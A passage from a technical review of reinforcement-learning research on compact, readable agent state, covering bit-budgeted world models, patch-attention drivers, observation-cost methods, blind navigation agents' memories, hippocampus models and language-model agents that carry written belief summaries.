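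Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies using few bits of information will often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained for, and they doubt that this can be avoided.

An agent trained with a bit budget copes better when observations are missing. The researchers took agents that had always received every observation in training and dropped observations at random during testing. With every observation available, all the methods performed about equally well on Walker and on HalfCheetah, a running task. As more observations were dropped, the agent with a bit budget lost reward more slowly than the recurrent agent and than standard agents with separately trained models. A model trained to save bits can therefore also fill in observations that are missing only at test time.

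They also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose under open-loop control. Imagine two copies of the agent, one that gets its representations from the encoder and one that gets them from the latent model. The information cost measures how much their episodes differ, so a low cost means that the copies behave similarly. More precisely,

$$
\text{return without looking} \ \ge\ \text{return with looking} - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2},
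$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is measured in natural units (a bit is about 0.69 of these).

This guarantee is useful only for extremely small budgets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average cost of 0.005 per step gives $C = 0.5$, so the agent could lose at most half of $R_{\max}$. At 0.02 per step, the agent could lose all of $R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The Walker budget of 0.3 bits is more than ten times too large for the bound to be useful, so the tests with missing observations are much better evidence.

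### A different driver with a smaller state

The budget also changes what the agent does. Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to drive along a simulated two-way road as fast as possible without crashing. Agents with tighter budgets overtook fewer cars, since overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are. When the researchers made overtaking impossible, an agent with a budget of 0.1 bits per observation left a longer gap to the car ahead. It used more information when another car was within 15 metres, so it stayed more than 30 metres back.

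The smaller state therefore comes from an agent that no longer overtakes, so researchers can't use it to learn what an overtaking driver keeps track of. The walking robot needed many more bits whenever a foot touched the ground, and with a tight budget it also changed its behavior, taking longer steps.

In HalfCheetah, the agent's representation became smaller as its budget fell. It used all 50 coordinates without a limit, 10 with a budget of 10 bits, and two with a budget of 0.3 bits. The agent also used more bits for observations that were more useful for earning future reward, so the state was compact and relevant to the task.

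Nobody established what the two remaining coordinates represented. Two numbers are easier to plot than 50, but each could combine several facts, such as the robot's speed and the angle of its body. The researchers could have trained a probe to predict such facts from the coordinates, but they did not report doing so.

The coordinates may encode actions rather than describe the world, so a person looking for an object's position in them might find an instruction to push left. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a representation can be seen as a compact code for a sequence of actions, because the latent model and policy can unroll it into many steps of behaviour. They tested this by training a robot arm to push an object and then using its representations as commands for new tasks. With one or two commands, each followed for 75 to 100 steps, the arm learned tasks such as opening a drawer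 much faster than from scratch.

### Seeing only ten patches

A budget can also limit which parts of an image the agent uses. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) shrinks each frame of a video game to 96 × 96 pixels and divides it into 529 overlapping patches. The agent selects ten patches and passes only their positions to its policy.

The selection works like a vote. Each patch is 7 × 7 pixels with three colours, so it consists of 147 numbers. Two small learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$, reduce each patch to two lists of four numbers. If $X$ contains all the patches, the votes are

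$$
A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{147}}\right).
$$

The softmax makes each row add up to 1, so each patch distributes a total weight of 1 among all the patches. The agent adds up the weight each patch receives and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. A recurrent network with 16 units then receives 20 numbers, the row and column of each selected patch.

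The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with about 4.7 million in Ha and Schmidhuber's world-model agent. It averaged 914 ± 15 in car racing, while the larger agent scored 906 ± 21, and a score of 900 counts as solving the task. The patch positions were enough for the policy because which patches are selected depends on what they contain. The highest-ranked patches showed the red and white markers at turns, so the policy could use a selected position to locate a turn.

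This budget covers only a small part of the screen, but the patch positions can carry up to 90 bits per frame, because there are about $2^{90}$ ways to choose and rank ten patches out of 529. That is far more than the 0.3 bits in the Walker experiment. The agent is easier to inspect because anyone can mark the ten patches on the original image and see where it is looking.

Ignoring the rest of the image also made the agent less sensitive to some changes in the scenery. Without further training, it scored 866 when Tang and colleagues changed the colours of the road and grass, and 900 when they put black bars at the sides of the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent scored 655 and 166 on the same tests. Its representation came from a network trained to reconstruct whole images, so irrelevant details could affect its driving.

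Other changes made the patch agent fail. When the researchers added a fake lane beside the track, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with an online video, the agent stopped and attended to a cat in the video. When they replaced the background with random noise, its score fell to −58.

Tang and colleagues also trained new agents with the noisy background. These agents looked only at the noise, yet still scored 452, 577 and 660 with five, ten and twenty patches. They describe this as a noise-avoiding policy, which means the agent could find the road from where the noise was. The marked patches therefore show places the agent was steering away from, not towards.

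The agent may not use the selected patches, even when they look sensible. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaced the square patches with whole regions of similar colour and let the agent select only one. This agent, with 1,406 parameters, scored 910 in car racing, compared with 889 for the patch agent trained on the same reduced schedule.

In the fireball game that Ha and Schmidhuber also used, Pinto and Tavares's agent ignored the fireballs. It watched the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which worked because the monsters aim at the agent's current position. The patch agent looked at fireballs and walls but did not score significantly better. Pinto and Tavares suspect it may also have relied on regular movement and ignored the fireballs' positions. The marked patches show what reached the recurrent network, but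 not what the network remembered or acted on.

### Paying for each look

Researchers can also let the agent see everything whenever it looks, but subtract a penalty from its reward each time. The agent's choice resembles a doctor's decision about whether a test is worth its cost and risk to the patient. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) trained agents to maximise their reward minus these penalties. During training, the agents gradually replaced penalised observations with their own estimates of the state.

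Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, found a flaw in that method. After each step, it updates two value estimates, one for acting and looking and one for acting without looking. It uses the same reward and next state for both, then subtracts the penalty for looking from the first. Looking therefore always gets the lower value, and the trained agent never looks, even when it should. The method also remembers only the most likely state, which may be wrong most of the time if many states are possible.

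Krale and his co-authors instead keep a belief state and calculate what a look would be worth. If $b'$ is the belief after the next action, the value of looking is

$$
-c + \gamma \sum_{s} b'(s)\Big[\max_{a} Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_b)\Big],
$$

where $c$ is the price, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_b$ is the best action for an agent that doesn't look. The part in brackets is how much the agent would gain in each state by knowing it was there. In their example, the best action without looking earns 0.8 on average and the right action in each state earns 1. The agent should look if the price is 0.2 or less.

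In the two-box example, the value of a look grows during a gap. Suppose a look always reveals where the object is, the object still switches boxes with probability 0.1 at each unseen step, and the agent must now choose a box, earning one point if it finds the object. One unseen step after a look, the agent is 90% sure where the object is, so another look is worth 0.10 points. After two unseen steps a look is worth 0.18, and after three it is worth 0.24. If each look deducts 0.2 points, the agent should choose a box without looking after one or two unseen steps, but look first after three.

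To save computation, Krale and colleagues have the agent choose each action as if it will know the true state at the next step. The agent then decides whether to observe, which incurs a penalty. This approach can lead the agent into situations where it has to keep observing, but they prove that it can't lose more than the penalty for observing at every step.

Their agent's belief is readable because it is a list of probabilities for states that the researchers defined in advance. This works in environments with a manageable number of states. In larger tasks, researchers often have to let a neural network learn its own representation of the relevant information.

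An agent may not need much memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) study tasks in which each action has its own probability of revealing the full state. If every action has the same probability, this is equivalent to random frame dropping. They show that in these tasks the agent needs to remember only the last state it observed and the actions it has taken since.

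Ryabchenko and Mou also prove that the agent can choose a sequence of actions each time it sees the state and follow that sequence until the next observation. It could therefore remember only which sequence it was following and how far it had got. That memory would be compact and sufficient for the task, but it wouldn't directly describe the current state. A task with continuous measurements, such as cart-pole, would require storing impractically many sequences, so a world model could be more efficient.

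Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, tested two agents with very simple ways of handling gaps. One decides at each step whether to look and otherwise acts on its last observation, with a label marking it as old. The other chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before looking again. These are the shares of steps at which they looked:

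| Task | Decides at every step | Repeats an action |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 73% | 44% |
| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | 49% | 69% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75% | 39% |

The agent that repeats actions balanced the pole longer, swung up the arm faster and landed more often. It did this without predicting the state during the gaps, so skipping observations is not evidence that an agent has a world model.

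The timing of the agents' observations is readable and often makes sense. In Pong, both agents looked less often when the ball was moving away from their paddle and more often when it was near either paddle. But the agent that decides at every step also tended to stop looking once it seemed on course to succeed. When it was wrong, it usually lost the point in Pong or took much longer to swing up the arm.

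The reward may have encouraged this. In pole balancing, the agents received 1.1 points for each step when they didn't look and 1 point for each step when they did. Other tasks also gave a bonus for not looking. Such a bonus can justify risks that a small penalty for each look would not.

Later work penalizes or limits observation in other ways. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), observing also changes the environment and can do harm later, so the agent has to consider more than an immediate penalty. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), the designer has the budget and decides where to install sensors before the agent starts. In a 3 × 3 grid, the agent can reach its goal as quickly on average with sensors in some squares as with sensors in all of them.

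### Learning which parts of the state to keep

Researchers can restrict which parts of a world model's state reach the policy instead of limiting what the model observes. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this with a learned mask $m$. They multiply each coordinate of DreamerV3's internal state $s_t$ by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and the policy receives only the result, $m \odot s_t$.

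They want the masked state to be sufficient and minimal. Roughly, it should contain every fact that directly affects the reward, along with the facts that determined those one step earlier, and nothing else. Training approximates this by maximising two scores:

$$
\text{sufficiency} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid m\odot s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad
\text{minimality} = I(m\odot s;\, g) - \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .
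$$

The first score is high when the masked state predicts the reward well. In the second, $g$ is a description of the task, or the reward if there is no description. The final term penalises every coordinate that the mask keeps.

Unlike Eysenbach and his co-authors, Feng and colleagues used probes to check what their compressed state contained. In a simulated task where a robot arm stacks cubes, they trained small networks to predict facts about the scene and tested them on separate data. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in each fact that the probe could predict:

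| Fact | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 |
| Cube orientation | 0.94 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 |
| Gripper orientation | 0.69 |
| How far the gripper is open | 0.21 |
| Cube size | 0.02 |

The average without cube size is 0.78, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for three other world models. This is strong evidence that most of the important facts were present. The paper's main text describes the probes as linear, but its appendix describes two-layer networks, which can extract facts stored in a more complicated form. The scores may therefore overstate how easy the state is to read.

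The two low scores have different explanations. Cube size stayed fixed, so tracking it would have helped the policy little. Whether the gripper is open seems much more relevant to picking up a cube, but Feng and colleagues say their training method had difficulty capturing such a fine detail. A learned mask can therefore leave out something a person would expect the task to require.

The data mattered at least as much as the mask. The robot learned to explore in ways that reveal hidden facts, for example by lifting two cubes that look the same but have different masses. When it explored randomly instead, the average $R^2$ fell to 0.31 and the score for mass fell to 0.03, because a mask can only keep facts that the world model has learned.

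The smaller state did not generally reduce performance. After two million steps, the agent had the highest success rate on seven of eight robot-arm tasks, and on the eighth it reached 96%, compared with DreamerV3's 98%. Removing the mask reduced performance most when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to new tasks. All these tests were in simulation.

As with the driving agents, restricting the state changed the behaviour. When the stacking policy received only positions, it picked up one cube, lifted it and placed it on the other. When it also received orientations, it found a shortcut for cubes that were close together and rotated one directly onto the other.

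## What does an agent remember when a whole sense is removed?

An agent that is penalized for each look can still look when it matters most, but removing a sense takes that choice away for the whole episode. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate houses without vision, then examined their memories. The memories held enough of each house's layout for a second agent to use them to take shortcuts.

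### Crossing an unknown house without vision

The houses are virtual replicas of real ones. At the start of an episode, the agent appears somewhere in a house and receives a goal, such as a point 5 metres north and 2 metres west of where it started. Its body is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres wide. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

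"Blind" means that the agent has no camera, hearing or sense of touch. At every step it still receives its exact position and heading relative to its starting point, the goal's coordinates, its last action and a signal that it is getting close to the goal. It therefore never has to work out where it is, but it does have to remember the layout of the walls, doorways and furniture it has come across. Without a collision sensor, it can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position has changed less than usual.

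The agent's network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with three layers of 512 units and no map-like component. Each unit carries two numbers from one step to the next, so the whole memory holds 3,072 numbers and starts blank in every episode.

Stopping at the goal earns 2.5 points. Every other step earns

$$
r_t = (d_t - d_{t+1}) - 0.001,
$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal along the shortest walkable route. A step away from the goal costs as much as the step back earns, so the progress terms add up to roughly the same total for every successful route. The pressure to take short routes comes only from the penalty of 0.001 per step and from a discount factor of 0.99. Because $d_t$ depends on where the walls are, the reward also conveys something about the layout of the training houses. The agent never receives it as an input, however, and all the tests took place in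 unfamiliar houses.

Training lasted about 2 billion steps in 483 houses. Wijmans and colleagues then tested the agent on 1,008 episodes in 18 new houses, with goals up to 30 metres away and shortest routes at least 10% longer than a straight line. They scored path efficiency as

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)},
$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $l_i$ is the length of the agent's route. An agent that walks 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 62.5% for that episode. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", which would give every successful route full marks.)

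| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule with an oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

An agent using the wall-following rule heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall to the other side. The oracle supplies the choice of left or right. The blind agent took more efficient routes without the oracle.

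The agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to nearby surfaces, comes from earlier work by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It trained on a larger set of houses, so the comparison with the blind agent isn't exact. The difference between the two agents' success rates is within the margin of error. But the blind agent takes worse routes, since it spends most of an episode close to a wall and often has to back out of dead ends.

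Removing vision does not always make an agent store the layout in its memory. Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house each, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. These agents' routes averaged 99% efficiency and did not follow walls, but the agents failed every time in a new environment. Training had stored the routes in their weights, so they had nothing to discover or remember during an episode. The main experiment avoids this problem because it tests agents in new houses.

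### How far back the memory reaches

To measure how much of the past the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues gave it only its last $k$ observations. At each step they cleared its memory, ran those observations through the network and let the agent act on the result. Success was close to zero with $k = 1$ and kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

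This test may give the agent a path it would never have taken if it had really started where the shortened history begins. Agents trained with a fixed memory length from the start did better at each length, so the task probably needs less than 1,000 steps of memory. But even agents trained with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, did not match those with unlimited memory. Training with longer memories also has side effects similar to those of very large batches, which may have held these agents back.

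### Four ways of reading the memory

**Collisions.** A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory, detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Wijmans and colleagues then penalised the probe for using many numbers and kept the ten with the largest weights, which still gave 96% accuracy. When they plotted these ten numbers, the agent's steps fell into four groups: collisions, clear forward moves and two groups of turns.

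Collisions are the most readable part of the agent's memory, but also the least surprising. The agent receives its position at every step, so it can detect a collision from its last action and last two positions. Being able to read collisions from the memory therefore doesn't show that the memory encodes where the walls are.

**Transplanted memory.** In the stronger test, a second blind agent started with the memory the first agent had after reaching the goal. The second agent had the same design and sensors, and had trained to repeat the first agent's journey using memories like this one. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

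Two controls show how much of that rise came from the trained memory. In one, the second agent started with a blank memory. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The trained memory beat both by 13 points of efficiency and 4 points of success, so the controls' efficiency must have been about 72%. About 9 of the 22 points of efficiency gained therefore did not come from what the first agent had learned to remember.

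Part of this arises because the researchers dropped episodes in which the first agent had failed, since those left no journey to repeat. Leaving the same episodes out of the first agent's average would raise it from 62.9% to about 66%. The researchers write that "the memories of a blind agent are as valuable as having vision", because the best agents with cameras scored about 84%. But those agents were crossing each house for the first time, while the second blind agent could draw on a completed journey.

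Still, the 13 points are good evidence that the memory contained useful facts about the house. The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel back from the goal to the start, so it held more than a list of moves to repeat. With the position and heading sensors switched off, a second agent could often complete journeys of up to 5 metres using the memory and its own past actions. In that setting the memory worked as a world model under open-loop control, though the researchers had to add a reward for facing the right way.

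Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the second agent travelled through places the first had never visited, for example by cutting across a room instead of following its walls. On episodes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second averaged 32 centimetres from the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the return journey. They compare this with zero, the figure for an exact copy. But 32 centimetres is little more than one forward step, so an agent that copied the path imprecisely could also be that far from it.

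**Floor plans.** The researchers trained another network, a decoder, to draw a plan of the house from the agent's final memory. The decoder marked each point as free floor or not, but only within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. They scored each plan by its overlap with the real one, meaning the area marked in both plans divided by the area marked in either. If two plans have equal marked areas and share half of that area, their overlap is 33%.

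The plans decoded from the trained agent's memory had an average overlap of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for those decoded from the memory of an untrained network with random weights. The trained agent's plans were still rough, and some of their detail came from the decoder itself. The decoder had learned that houses contain corridors, so when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall that the agent could not have observed. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory alone could not produce such predictions.

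A fourth set of decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from a different episode. The decoders were less accurate on detours, where the agent had gone out and come back. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% included at least one detour, and the average detour lasted 101 steps.

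Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours because they don't help it reach the goal. The memory would then be task-relevant in the strict sense that it leaves out what the task doesn't need. This would also limit what a person could recover, since a floor plan drawn from the memory would be least reliable for the rooms where the agent got lost.

The errors could also arise because a decoder that is unsure about the past guesses that the agent took a fairly direct route, which is wrong when the agent took a detour. The second agents' routes don't settle the matter either. The agents with a trained memory cut out more than twice as much of the detours as the controls did, but an agent that clearly remembered a dead end would also avoid it.

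### The same test on an agent that can see

The case for hiding observations assumes that agents don't remember what they can look at again. If that is right, floor plans should be harder to read from the memory of an agent that has vision. In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues tested this on an agent with a depth camera as well as the position and heading sensors. This is the most direct test of the idea in this literature, and the result was mixed.

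| Memory and measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera, overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free points and the share of blocked points that the decoder labels correctly. Training raised the balanced accuracy of what the decoder read from the sighted agent's memory, but slightly lowered its overlap.

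The two measures can disagree because overlap rewards crude guesses. If 43% of the points are free floor, a decoder that marks every point as free will score 43% on overlap and 50% on balanced accuracy without using the memory at all. The untrained network's scores are close to these. If its decoder was doing something similar, balanced accuracy is the better guide, and the sighted agent did remember a little of the layout.

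Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the test gives no convincing evidence either way on whether sighted agents build such maps. They suggest that a map will emerge only if the learning problem has no easier solution. Unlike a blind agent, an agent with a depth camera might learn to head for whatever open space it sees in the direction of the goal, and do well without combining what it saw in different rooms.

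This explanation fits the case for hiding observations, but so do the scores of an experiment in which vision made no difference to memory and something else did. The untrained networks provide a warning here. Their overlap was 12.5% in the blind experiment and 42.9% in the sighted one, a gap of 30 points that cannot come from anything an agent had learned to remember. Several things changed between the two experiments:

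- The sighted agent and its decoder used houses from only one of the two collections, and the tests took place in different houses.
- The sighted agent's network included a large image-processing part. Even with random weights, such a network may pass on some information about nearby walls.
- A sighted agent takes shorter routes and doesn't need to follow walls, so it encounters less of the house, and its path says less about where the walls are.
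- Its memory may be in a different format. Wijmans and colleagues mention a sparse graph of places and the connections between them, with vision filling in the rest. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could miss that.

The transplant would have been a useful second test, but it wasn't practical because sighted agents already take nearly perfect routes, so a second agent would have almost no room to improve.

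A cleaner experiment would use one network design and one set of houses, and vary only how often the agent receives the depth image. If agents with a peek probability of 10% had more readable floor plans in memory than agents that saw every image, that would strongly support the idea, whereas the existing result is only compatible with it.

### Foragers that had to be taught to store their position

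The blind navigators receive their position at every step, but the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) do not. They live on a 96 × 96 grid and see only the 9 × 11 patch around them. They have to find cows and water, sleep when tired and avoid predators, and they earn reward by keeping health, food, water and energy above half. Each episode has a new map.

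The agents used their memory. A version without recurrent connections did much worse and often got stuck in small loops. Agents with these connections first explored in widening circles, then returned to food patches they had found earlier. Across 7,978 returns, they preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators.

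Simmons-Edler and colleagues then used linear probes to read the agents' movements from the 512 numbers in their recurrent state. From the state at one moment, the probes could estimate where the agent had been and would be, up to 50–100 steps away. But besides earning reward, these agents had been trained to output their position relative to the start. In agents trained without this objective, the probes did no better than chance.

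A linear probe could find the agent's position in the network's 512 numbers, which is unsurprising because the objective trained the network to make position easy to read from those same numbers. The informative result is that training on reward alone did not produce a position that a linear probe could read, even though an agent that sees only 99 of 9,216 squares has plenty of reason to keep track of where it is.

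Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer that the agent can't learn to encode its position from reward alone. The performance results partly support this, because removing the objective made agents do worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. But a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and the agents without the objective moved in much the same way as the others. Those agents may have relied on landmarks or rough directions, which the probes did not test for.

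These results are compatible with those from the blind navigators, because the two kinds of agent lack different information. The navigators know their position but have to remember the walls, while the foragers can see what is near them but have to work out their position by adding up their moves. Wijmans and colleagues also used more flexible decoders for floor plans and past positions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

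The extra objective is an easy way to get a readable state. It trained the network to store a specific fact in a specific form, and it also improved performance in large arenas. It works only for facts the designer thinks of in advance and can measure during training.

### Thinning out vision instead of removing it

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, greatly reduced their agent's visual input without removing it entirely. They based the design on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

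The agent has to find an invisible reward in a maze. An image network reduces each view to 16 features, and a high threshold keeps each feature inactive except for about 2.5% of the time. If the features were independent, none would be active on about two-thirds of steps ($0.975^{16} \approx 0.67$). The agent would then resemble one with a peek probability of about 33%, except that what it sees depends on its location rather than on chance.

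Its memory has one chain of 71 units for each feature. An active feature switches on the first eight units of its chain, and this block of activity then moves along by one unit per step until it drops off the end. The memory is therefore a slightly blurred record of which features were active and how long ago. A person can read the timing directly because the designers built it in, but the features themselves may not mean anything to them.

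Lin and colleagues compared this memory with an LSTM of similar size, using both the thinned-out input and a dense version without the threshold:

| Visual input | Chain memory, success rate | LSTM, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 86% | 56% |
| Dense | 71% | 93% |

The effect of removing most of an agent's input depends on its type of memory. The LSTM's score fell by 37 points, while the chain memory's score rose. Lin and colleagues think the threshold removes weak, noisy signals that the chains would otherwise preserve along with the useful ones. They think an LSTM, by contrast, can add up many weak signals until they become informative.

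They also looked for maps of the maze in the agents' units. In the agent with sparse input and a chain memory, many units became active only in one part of the maze, as place cells do. In the LSTM agent with dense input, most units responded across scattered areas. The two agents differ in both input and memory, so either could explain the more readable maps. Testing an LSTM with sparse input and a chain memory with dense input would separate the two effects. The threshold also guarantees that each feature will be active in only a few places, which makes it easier for the units that receive it to respond to a single area.

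Lin and colleagues intervened directly on some of this spatial code, which was not done with the floor plans. They scrambled the output connections of the 32 units that carried the most information about location, in a 128-unit layer that takes input from the chains. The success rate fell by 4.9%, and the average journey grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Scrambling the 32 least informative units did no harm. This suggests that the agent used the location code to find its way. However, their measure of information also rises with a unit's overall activity, so they may have scrambled the most active units in the layer, which would disturb the agent whatever those units represented.

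The maze also keeps the same walls in every episode, so this agent, like the blind agents trained in a single house, can learn much of the layout in its weights. A coarse depth reading, which bypasses the memory, also helps it avoid walls.

### Masked inputs in models of the hippocampus

Neuroscientists train similar networks to predict sensory input, without any reward, to study how the brain might form maps. In one model, a simulated animal moves around a grid with coloured floor tiles and sees the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. A recurrent network receives each view and action and predicts what comes next. Daniel Levenstein, who led the work, recalls in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025) that his team was stuck for some time with a network that had developed place cells but no replay.

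Replay is activity that traces a path through the environment while the network receives no input. It is a good test of a map because the network must get from place to place using only what it has stored. According to *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, every form of predictive learning tested produced cells tuned to places, but replay appeared only in networks that had recurrent connections, received the animal's head direction and predicted several observations in a row. *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation* (Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues, 2025) adds that predicting sequences, unlike predicting only the next step, arranged the whole cell population's activity into a continuous map of the space.

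A researcher could therefore find dozens of units that each respond to one location, and label them all correctly, even though the network can't get from one location to another without seeing. Finding readable units is not enough to show that a network has a usable map. The same caution applies to the place-like units in Lin and colleagues' agent.

Training a model to make longer predictions was found to produce better maps. Masking inputs during training might encourage the same kind of map, because withholding images from Hu's driving model also trained it to predict several steps ahead. But the finding about longer predictions doesn't establish that masking produces better maps, since the two are different changes to training.

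*REMI* (2025) trained another model of the hippocampus on randomly masked sensory inputs. The network formed an internal map of the space it could move through and could simulate a path from its current location to a remembered goal. In a version with realistic indoor scenes, a decoder turned the simulated steps into images, so a person could see the planned route. Masking is therefore compatible with a usable and partly readable map, but showing that it causes one would require training the same network on complete inputs and finding that its map was worse.

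## Can language-model agents be made to carry their state in readable text?

Researchers had to train decoders to read the navigators' memories because those agents stored everything as lists of numbers. A language-model agent can store what it knows in words, but it normally receives its full history of actions and observations at every step, so it doesn't need a separate record. If researchers delete that history and let the agent act only on a summary it wrote itself, anything it carries from one step to the next must pass through text that a person can read.

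In theory this need not hurt performance, since a correct belief state is enough for choosing actions. But language models write their summaries without calculating exact probabilities, and can leave things out or get them wrong.

### Two calls at every step

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built an agent that calls the same language model, $\pi$, twice at each step $t$. The first call updates the belief, and the second uses it to choose an action:

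$$
b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \text{task},\, b_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_{t-1},\, \text{update}), \qquad
a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \text{task},\, b_t,\, \text{choose}).
$$

Here $b$ is the written belief, $a$ is an action and $o$ is the observation that followed it. "Task" stands for the task's instructions, and "update" and "choose" are short prompts for a belief and an action, respectively. The model may reason at length in either call, but the program discards that reasoning before the next step.

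MEM1, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, uses one call per step and carries the model's whole reasoning forward as its memory, so facts and deliberation are mixed together. With two calls, one for the belief and one for the reasoning, researchers can inspect, grade or shorten the belief without interfering with the reasoning.

Wordle, a game in which a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, shows how an update works. In this example, the secret word is GUARD and the model is DeepSeek R1.

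| | Content |
|---|---|
| Old belief | No C, O, N or Y; R is in position 1, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Action | Guess STARE |
| Observation | No S, T or E; A is correct in position 3 and R in position 4 |
| New belief | No C, O, N, Y, S, T or E; A is in position 3 and R in position 4 |

The new belief leaves out which guess ruled out which letter, information the agent doesn't need. It also drops that R can't be in position 2. This matters only if the word has two Rs, but it shows how easily a rewrite can lose a fact.

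### What the agents lost with their history

Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on 40 tasks in each of five environments: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game, and a customer-service task in which the agent diagnoses a fault. They compared agents that had only the summary with agents that had the full history. In a control, the agents wrote a summary of their beliefs but also kept the history, which separates the effect of writing the summary from the effect of depending on it.

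| Model | Largest fall in success with only the summary | Length of summary at step 20, as a share of the history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% |

The drops in success rate are from each model's worst environment, so they overstate the typical loss. With 40 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which makes small differences hard to interpret. But where the summary-only agents did much worse than those with the full history, they generally did worse than the control too. Most of the loss therefore came from deleting the history rather than from writing the summary.

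The control also supports the idea that agents don't rely on memory when they can look things up. When DeepSeek R1 had both its belief and the history, it often ignored the belief and reasoned again from the history. Without the history, it reasoned directly from the belief. In environments where removing the history did not reduce success, it used 62% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to choose its actions.

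Newer models have superseded all three, so the size of these losses is out of date, but the mistakes are still informative. In one game of Mastermind, the secret code was 4518. In its belief, DeepSeek R1 had correctly narrowed the code to 45 followed by one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was not in the code. That left three possible codes, 4518, 4527 and 4537.

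While updating its belief, however, R1 relied on earlier feedback that it had never received. It concluded that 7 must be the last digit and kept only 4527 and 4537. Its new belief was short and clear, but it was wrong. R1 could have checked its earlier guesses if it had the full history, but with only the summary, it would have to waste guesses until the feedback contradicted its belief.

A whole summary can be readable but inaccurate, as in a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, R1's summary described a strapless bridal top, while Gemini's described a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Some of these errors may have come from GPT-4o-mini, the language model that answered the questions. Gemini had listed every answer it received, and its summaries grew longer than the full history in both this game and the city game. R1's summary was more compact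 but no closer to the answer.

### Training models to write better summaries

Task success is a weak training signal for summaries, because one score for a whole episode doesn't show which update lost an important fact. Lidayan and colleagues therefore added belief grading. At each update, the model writes more than one belief from the same information, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They tried this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

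The first test was a three-character version of Wordle called Combination Lock. The grader calculates from the history which characters are still possible in each position, and gives the model's written belief one point if it matches exactly and zero otherwise. Early in training, after learning that 1 and 2 were not in the lock, the model still wrote that position 1 could be 1 or 2.

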